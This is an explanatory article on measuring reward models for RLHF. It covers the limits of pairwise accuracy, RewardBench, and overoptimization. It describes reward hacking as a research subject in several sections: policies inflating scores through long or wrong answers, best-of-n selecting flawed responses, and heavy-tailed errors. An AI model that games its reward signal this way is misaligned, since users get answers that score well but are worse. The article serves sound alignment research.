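# Measuring how well reward models withstand optimization, beyond pairwise preference accuracy

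## What is a reward model, and what does pairwise accuracy measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers use it in place of human judges, who cannot grade every response that a language model produces during training. Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022, and the procedure was also used to train ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It suits qualities that people can judge but no program can check, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

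The policy is the language model that the reward model steers. Training a policy is expensive, so developers want to know how good a reward model is before they use it to train one. They usually measure this by pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in a fixed set for which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

### From human comparisons to a score

Most developers still follow, in outline, the pipeline from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the policy to score well on the reward model.

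Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one, which is a reason to collect comparisons. They give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second response. The training data contains a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one, and sometimes a rating of how strong the preference was. It usually doesn't include the reason for the choice, which in this example could be the correct name, the polite caveat or the greater length.

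To get from such records to a score, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) gives a simpler form,

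P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores mean a probability of one half. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all pairs. If the chosen response leads by two points the loss is 0.13. If it trails by one point the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the right order. Liu and colleagues note that, for a score that is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. In practice the network is a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

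The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and the data give no basis for comparing a 3 on one prompt with a 2 on another.

### What the score is for

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes it as the simplest possible method that a reward can guide, and researchers often compare reinforcement learning against it.

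Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself, this process can carry the policy far from the sensible text it started with. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance and maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where β sets how heavily distance counts. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance for short. To compute it, take responses from the optimized policy, divide each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithm of the ratio. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a distance of one nat means that the policy's typical response has become about 2.7 times as probable as before.

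Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, is a form of reinforcement learning that keeps each policy update small. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the probability ratio just described.

### Pairwise accuracy, with an example

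Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a formal definition. Let g(x, y) be the true quality of a response, and let D be a distribution over pairs of responses to the prompt x. Then

accuracy = probability, over pairs (y, y′) from D, that sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′))

and the accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean over the prompts. With human votes as the standard, this is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Votes can also end in a tie, and evaluators have to decide what to do with those. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, left them out.

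The table shows invented scores from three reward models on three prompts. Each cell gives the chosen response's score, then the rejected response's score.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 100 °C | 90 °C | 2.0 / 0.5 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 2.0 / 0.5 |
| Decline a dinner invitation | A warm note | A slightly stiff note | 1.2 / 1.0 | 4.0 / −3.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
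| What is the maximum daily dose of this painkiller? | The correct dose | A dangerous overdose | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.3 |

Every model orders two pairs correctly and one wrongly, so all three have an accuracy of 67%.

Models A and B succeed and fail on the same prompts, but their scores are otherwise very different. Model B gives the right and wrong boiling points nearly the same score, yet scores two acceptable notes seven points apart. The Bradley-Terry loss reflects the size of these gaps, averaging 0.61 for A and 0.48 for B, while accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. This matters little for best-of-n sampling, which also selects by order, but reinforcement learning responds to the size of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten preserves every ranking but changes the optimal policy just as dividing β by ten would. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair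 the same way and still lead to different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Models A and C each misrank a different one of the three pairs. Model A's mistake could put someone in hospital, while model C's would make a user's note to a friend less warm. Both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount because the metric weights every pair equally, regardless of the stakes or the size of the gap in quality.

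Pairwise accuracy also doesn't cover responses outside the table. Suppose the policy sometimes answers the first question with a page-long essay on steam and atmospheric pressure that wrongly concludes 90 °C, and model A gives this essay 3.5 points. Model A's accuracy stays at 67%, but best-of-n sampling will pick the essay over the correct answer, which scores 2.0, whenever the essay turns up. Razin and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so accuracy measured on other prompts and other models' responses may be misleading.

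The accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how often the people labeling the pairs agree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. On pairs like these, accuracy in the low 70s may already be close to the limit, and differences of a point or two between good reward models are weak evidence that one is better.

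### The first RewardBench

Such disagreement was one reason Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built a separate test, *RewardBench*. Developers had mostly checked reward models on held-out portions of their training data, where disagreement among annotators caps accuracy at 60 to 70%. RewardBench instead favours pairs with a verifiable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement, so a good reward model should get all of them right. It became the standard static test. A year later, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) still described it as the most widely used when they introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor with four candidates per prompt.

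Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, one chosen response and one rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately. If the chosen response scores higher, the item is a win. The score for a subset is its percentage of wins, and random guessing gives 50%. The items fall into four sections.

| Section | Pairs | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's reply against a weak model's reply |
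| Chat Hard | 456 | A reply that follows the instruction against a polished one that answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer; also a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error |

The overall score is a weighted average of five section scores. The fifth section, about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets, has half the weight of each of the others. Within Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues weighted the 447 mathematics pairs so that together they count as much as the 984 code pairs, which makes one mathematics pair worth about 2.2 code pairs. These weights correct for subset size and don't reflect how serious an error is. In the published results, the best open model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

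A test like this is easy to run because it only requires scoring about six thousand fixed responses. Frick and colleagues regard training a policy on each reward model and seeing how good it is as the ultimate test, but they call that prohibitively expensive. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that when a trained policy turns out badly, the result alone does not show whether the reward model or the policy training was at fault.

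### Proxy, gold signal and overoptimization

A reward model is a proxy for a gold signal, the standard the evaluator has decided to trust, which may be human votes, an exact answer check, or a second, stronger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold signal because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed. As they optimized against smaller proxies, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization is the stage at which more optimization still raises the proxy score but the gold score stalls or drops. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

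The textbook cause is a bias toward long answers. Reward models often score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). People do prefer fuller answers in some contexts, so a high score for a long answer does not by itself show bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore examines the bias in school mathematics, where a terse answer and a wordy one can be equally correct, and defines the fault as favouring a wrong answer because it is wordier.

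The boiling-point question shows how such a bias leads to overoptimization. Suppose 60% of the policy's responses are short and correct, 39% are short and wrong, and 1% are the long, wrong essay. Model A scores them about 2.0, 0.5 and 3.5, respectively. For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The chance of selecting each kind of response can be calculated from n, the percentages and the scores.

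| n | KL distance (nats) | Average proxy score | Correct answers (gold signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.43 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.02 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.95 | 37% |
| 500 | 5.2 | 3.49 | 0.7% |

With four draws, model A helps, because it reliably ranks the short correct answer above the short wrong one and the essay seldom appears. With a hundred draws, the essay is more likely than not to appear, and model A picks it whenever it does. Yet model A correctly orders 97.5% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect response drawn at random from the original policy, because only one incorrect response in forty is the essay.

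## How well does pairwise accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

The boiling-point example was designed to make accuracy fail. To test how far accuracy can be trusted with real models, researchers optimize a policy against each of several reward models and check whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies.

### Early reports of a weak link

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, and one on a mix of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO and tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks. They also tried best-of-16 sampling on the benchmarks that call for longer answers.

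| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO | School mathematics after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. All four reward models improved the policy by similar amounts from its pre-PPO average of 56.8. The prompts may explain part of the result, because Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on UltraFeedback prompts, which favours reward models trained only on UltraFeedback. But when they added mathematics and coding prompts, the average for the policy trained against the 13B mix model fell further, to 60.9. Four reward models are too few to estimate a correlation.

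Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claiming that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps to judge the relevance, factuality or completeness of long answers. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. On every task, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. They attribute this to overfitting but leave investigating it to future work.

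This experiment is weak evidence that higher accuracy harms the trained policy. Its gold signal came from three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, each only about a point more accurate than the best reward model it helped to assess. A policy could therefore score poorly because of the gold models' mistakes as easily as because of its own.

### Ninety pairs of proxy and gold

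Public reward models differ in size, training data and many other ways, and a benchmark average doesn't show how good the policy would have been if trained with a perfect reward model. Wen and colleagues avoided both problems by making their own reward models and using them as gold signals for one another.

They collected 112,400 preference pairs from eight public datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They chose the flips so that, for example, a training set with 5% of its labels flipped and one with 15% flipped would disagree on 10% of the pairs. They then used each reward model as the gold signal with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 proxy-gold pairs. Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy and the gold model rank the same way.

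Wen and colleagues optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model in two ways, by best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty. They used the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench, so best-of-n alone required nearly 35 million scored responses. All ninety comparisons needed only ten policies per method, because each policy serves as the proxy's policy in some pairs and the gold model's policy in others.

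Policy regret is the gold score lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold signal. A strict definition compares the policy with the best one available within the same KL distance, but nobody knows what that best policy is. Wen and colleagues therefore estimate regret with the normalised drop ratio (NDR). Write G(π) for the average gold score of a policy π. Then

NDR = (G(π_proxy) − G(π_start)) / (G(π_gold) − G(π_start))

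where π_start is the starting policy, and π_proxy and π_gold are the policies obtained by optimizing it against the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. Suppose optimizing the gold model raises the gold score from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimizing the proxy raises it to 2.5. The NDR is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Despite the name, a high value means little regret. Zero means that the proxy brought no improvement, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse. (The sentence below the formula in the paper swaps the two policies, but the formula itself is right.)

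| Agreement between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Ignoring ties, the Kendall figures mean that if you pick two cases at random, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher NDR about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% under PPO.

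Mean reciprocal rank is closer to a developer's problem, which is to pick one reward model. For each gold model, it takes the most accurate of the nine proxies and scores its policy's rank as 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Picking a proxy at random would average 0.31. The most accurate proxy averaged 0.517 under PPO, about the same as always coming second.

So accuracy was a useful predictor of NDR in this experiment, and a better one for best-of-n than for PPO. But proxies with nearly the same accuracy still led to quite different NDRs. Some of that spread is unavoidable. If two reward models swap roles, their accuracy stays the same because they still agree on the same pairs, but the NDR usually changes. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in their results.

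Three decimal places overstate the precision of the coefficients, since all ninety pairs come from ten reward models. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with different KL penalties. The Spearman correlation was 0.484 with no penalty, 0.501 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.669 with 0.05 and 0.627 with 0.10. The no-penalty result should match the 0.610 from the main experiment, and they don't explain why it is lower. Mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 with no penalty to 0.375 with the largest, so accuracy became better at ranking the reward models overall but worse at identifying the best one.

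Random label flips are also a fairly mild kind of error. A real reward model is more likely to have a consistent fault, such as favoring long answers. Wen and colleagues also used best-of-n to test reward models that differed in the size of their base model (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) or in how much of the training data they used. The correlation was much lower for the reward models that differed in training data, possibly because their accuracies were so close.

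### The choice of test prompts and responses

A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it, and accuracy on some pairs predicts the trained policy's quality better than accuracy on others. Wen and colleagues split RewardBench by prompt type and correlated accuracy on each type with the NDR on the same type.

| Prompt type | Spearman correlation, best-of-n | Spearman correlation, PPO |
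|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Under best-of-n, accuracy tends to predict the NDR better when both are measured on the same type of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the NDR on mathematics, while the correlations for accuracy on the other four types were only 0.24 to 0.34. The exception was Chat, where accuracy on Chat Hard predicted the results better (0.68) than accuracy on Chat did, perhaps because most reward models get the easy Chat pairs right. Under PPO the pattern did not hold, and even accuracy on safety prompts predicted the mathematics results better (0.31) than accuracy on mathematics did. Wen and colleagues suspect that the prompt types interfere with one another, since PPO trains a single policy on all of them at once.

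They also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts or replace them with new prompts of the same type. This had less effect on the correlation under best-of-n than under PPO, where the Spearman correlation weakened steadily as the share grew.

Wen and colleagues found no reliable benefit from testing a reward model on responses from the language model it will be used to optimize. With test responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were optimizing, the correlation was 0.644 for best-of-n and 0.648 for PPO. With RewardBench's original responses, which come from many models, it was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. The gain under PPO is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.047 across resampled test sets. However, the Llama responses were generated before optimization, and PPO can make the model write quite different ones.

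The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from particular quality ranges. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted the results of best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted the results of PPO. This is probably because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model eventually has to distinguish mostly between good responses and better ones. Using more than two responses per prompt also raised the correlation between accuracy and policy quality.

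### Accuracy on unseen prompts and responses

A test pair can be new to a reward model because the prompt is new, because the responses come from unfamiliar language models, or both. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) measures accuracy separately for each combination.

| | Responses from the language models used in training | Responses from other language models |
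|---|---|---|
| **Training prompts** | In-domain | Response-disjoint |
| **New prompts** | Prompt-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |

A held-out slice of the training data typically shares no prompts with the rest, but its responses come from the same sources. Good accuracy on it therefore doesn't show how well the reward model will score responses from a new source. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy's responses change during training.

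Hong and colleagues compared ordinary Bradley-Terry training with a version that discourages extreme scores. The modified reward models were consistently more accurate on unseen inputs, and the policies trained against them agreed better with the gold preference model. In a larger experiment with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the modification made the policy's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, by 7%. These results fit the idea that accuracy on unseen pairs predicts policy quality, but they don't isolate the effect of accuracy. The size of the scores also matters, so discouraging extreme ones could improve the policy even if accuracy stayed the same.

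*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a reward model's accuracy on pairs drawn from the current policy, in a toy experiment where the "responses" are points in a plane. The reward model starts out accurate, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves away from its starting point, and the true reward rises and then falls. A fixed test set would have shown only the high initial accuracy. The researchers then retrained the reward model with importance weights, which give more influence to training examples that the new policy has become more likely to produce. Retraining made the reward model more accurate near the new policy and allowed the policy to improve again.

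### Tests with public reward models

More recent studies have looked at reward models that developers use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained against the largest scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a higher ArenaHard score. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained against the 7B reward model, while its answer length was much more stable with the 72B model.

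In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 public reward models, with three runs for each combination. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs less computing power than PPO, and took the reward model ArmoRM as the gold signal. The reward models' accuracy on prompts from the policies' training set ranged from 77.8% to 86.4%. The table gives some of the gains in gold score and the Spearman correlation between gain and accuracy, which was calculated from the published results.

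| Policy | Correlation | Gain with the most accurate reward model | Largest gain | Gain with internlm2-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.220 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | 0.376 | 0.457 | −1.945 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | 0.236 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 2.187 | 2.257 | −0.969 |

Choosing the most accurate reward model produced a gain 3% to 26% smaller than the largest. For Llama-3.2-3B, this was no better than choosing at random, which would give an expected gain of 0.281, the average over all 13 reward models.

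The last column shows that the same reward model can improve one policy and damage others. The reward model internlm2-1.8B, whose accuracy of 82.8% is in the middle of the range, badly damaged two of the policies but gave OLMo-2-1B the largest gain of all. Another reward model, with an accuracy of 82.6%, improved Llama-3.2-1B by 0.390. A reward model's accuracy on these prompts is the same whichever policy it trains, so accuracy could not have predicted internlm2's opposite effects. Differences in the scale of the scores don't explain them, because Shang and colleagues rescaled the rewards in every training batch.

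When they measured accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the policies' own training prompts, its correlation with the gains became negative. This supports Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy is less useful when the prompts don't match.

These correlations are far below the 0.610 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, probably in part because they come from a narrower range of reward models. Wen and colleagues included some that they had deliberately spoiled, whereas all 13 of Shang and colleagues' models lie within nine points of one another. Telling a bad reward model from a good one is much easier than ranking several good ones. *R-Align* (2026) also reports weak correlations, between 0.22 and 0.38, for models whose accuracies on one benchmark were nearly all between 73% and 76%. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted PPO results among low-scoring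 reward models, but that all the decent ones produced similarly good results.

Accuracy is therefore most useful for screening out poor reward models, though it can also screen out useful ones. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of Shang and colleagues' 13 models and a RewardBench 2 score of 30.6, against 84.1 for the top model. Yet it gave Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B their second-largest gains.

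## Why can an accurate reward model still produce a poor policy?

Accuracy measures the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly, but not where on the reward scale its mistakes fall or how far apart its scores are. Either can determine how optimization changes the policy.

### Independent noise

The simplest error is random noise. Suppose the proxy score of a response is

r = g + z

where g is the gold score and z is an error that has nothing to do with g. Let both follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ_g and σ_z. The correlation between proxy and gold is then

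ρ = σ_g / √(σ_g² + σ_z²)

Wen and colleagues used this model to work out how accuracy should relate to overoptimization. They wrote accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but it has a simple closed form. Draw two responses at random. The gap in their gold scores and the gap in their proxy scores are again normal, with correlation ρ. Geometrically, two such gaps behave like the projections of a random point onto two lines that cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The projections have opposite signs for a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions, and those are the pairs that the reward model misorders. So

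accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Among responses with a proxy score of c, the average gold score is ρ²c. Optimizing against the proxy therefore raises the gold score by only ρ² times the gain in proxy score, on average, and the rest of the gain is noise. Best-of-n sampling with the gold score would raise the gold score more. The NDR is the gold-score gain from selecting by proxy divided by the gain from selecting by gold, and it equals exactly ρ, whatever n is.

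| Accuracy | Correlation ρ (equal to the NDR under best-of-n) | Share of proxy gain that is real, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The more candidates the reward model scores, the more the highest score is due to luck.

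If all errors were noise of this kind, a developer would need to know only the accuracy, because it would determine ρ, and ρ would determine the result. The proxy score would overstate progress, but the gold score would keep rising as long as the proxy score did, because a constant share of every gain would be real.

When Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the ratio of gold to proxy score under best-of-n, some pairs of real reward models fell well away from the predicted curve. Gold scores hardly dropped as n grew when the gold signal was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When it was the one trained on 15% flipped labels, gold scores dropped noticeably for nearly every proxy, even though some of these pairs had similar accuracy to pairs in the first group. Independent normal noise can't produce a drop, so some of the errors must depend on the response.

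### Rare errors at the top of the scale

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, and a reward model gives these responses its highest score but orders all other pairs correctly. A random pair contains a bad response with probability 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%, so accuracy falls by at most 0.2 points. In a test of 2,985 random pairs, the size of RewardBench, about six pairs would contain one. That is too few to notice, since the standard error on a test of this size is 0.7 points for a reward model with 80% accuracy.

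Best-of-n sampling picks a bad response whenever at least one turns up among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Chance of picking a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 22.6% |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 64.1% |

Under the noise model, 99.8% accuracy would mean that more than 99.99% of the proxy gain was real. Here, with the same accuracy, the answer is bad nearly two-thirds of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further, because a policy that produces only the bad responses, in their original proportions, is only log 1,000 = 6.9 nats from the starting policy.

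Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as n grows, the average gold score can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They claim this for any gold score that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. The boiling-point example becomes a counterexample if one response in a million is a flawless essay with a higher proxy score than the flawed essay. The share of correct answers then rises to 94% at n = 4, falls below 1% at n = 500, and rises again to nearly 100% at n = 10 million. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if the average gold score changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

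### Responses the test did not cover

The rare error shows up in random pairs from the policy if the test is large enough, but a test that uses other responses may miss it. More generally, a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to a policy with high regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

A short inequality shows why. Suppose that the proxy and gold scores differ by ε on average over the test distribution, ignoring sign. Suppose also that optimization makes no response more than K times as probable as it is in that distribution. The average error on the optimized policy's responses is then at most Kε. The reward model may overrate the policy it produced by that much, and underrate the policy that the gold signal would have produced by as much again. Hence

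policy regret ≤ 2Kε

If the test responses come from the same starting policy that best-of-n samples from, K is n. If gold scores run from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.13 at n = 64. At n = 500 the bound reaches 1, the largest possible regret. If the optimized policy produces a response that the test distribution never does, K is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however low the test error is.

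A KL penalty is supposed to limit this danger, but it restricts the average log probability ratio, not the largest ratio. Raising a one-in-a-billion response to 1% of the policy's output makes it ten million times as probable but adds only 0.15 nats to the KL divergence.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how extreme the scores of rare responses can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again using a proxy that is the sum of a gold score and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In their first theorem, they prove that if the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy score, however high, and any positive KL distance from the starting policy, however small, some distribution achieves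 at least that score within that distance.

The proof moves a little probability a long way. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above it to c/t. These scores are all greater than t, so they add at least c to the average. The cost in KL distance is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

which goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. For instance, let the probability of exceeding x be 1/x³ for x above 1, and set c = 10. With t = 1,000 the average rises by about 15 points at a cost of 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000 it rises by the same amount at a cost of 0.0024 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, with a probability of e^(−x), a rise of 15 points costs at least 12.2 nats.

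Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, assuming that the score depends only on the finished response. If the gold score is light-tailed but heavy-tailed error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score but almost no KL distance from the starting policy and no better gold score. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to keep increasing both the reward and the KL distance.

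They also prove a reassuring result for light tails. If the gold score and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold score has no upper limit, then the best policy's gold score grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. The reason is easy to see from the form of that policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by

exp(r/β) = exp(g/β) × exp(z/β)

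up to a constant. When z is independent of g, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of gold scores. The policy reaches the same gold score as if it had optimized the gold signal with the same β, and merely spends extra KL distance on chasing noise.

Independence is the crucial assumption. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues let the gold score follow a standard normal distribution, and give the proxy a normal error with standard deviation 2 for responses whose gold score lies between −1 and 1. All other responses have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet the highest proxy scores nearly all go to middling responses with lucky errors, so selecting ever higher proxy scores stops improving the gold score. (The footnote gives the limiting gold score as 0. It should be 1, but either way it stays finite where optimizing the gold signal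 would raise it forever.)

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that output the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, a very small gain for that much divergence. A stronger search might find a sequence that offers a better tradeoff.

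Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, meaning that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. The rare error in the previous example and a bias towards long answers are both of this kind.

Pairwise accuracy does not measure how heavy the tails are, because applying an increasing function to every score can make a light tail heavy or a heavy tail light without changing the order of any pair.

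### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also fail even if it ranks every response correctly. Policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO and RLOO, raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of the others. Each response's contribution to the update is proportional to its score's distance from that average, so if all the likely responses score nearly the same, the policy barely changes.

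Razin and colleagues measure the spread by reward variance:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score for prompt x)²

where the responses y come from the policy. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent responses. Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

C × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. This holds whether one measures progress by the proxy or by the gold signal. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The constant C depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The proof idealizes training as infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

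The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, showing that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. However, this improvement is measured in the reward being optimized, which may be a poor proxy.

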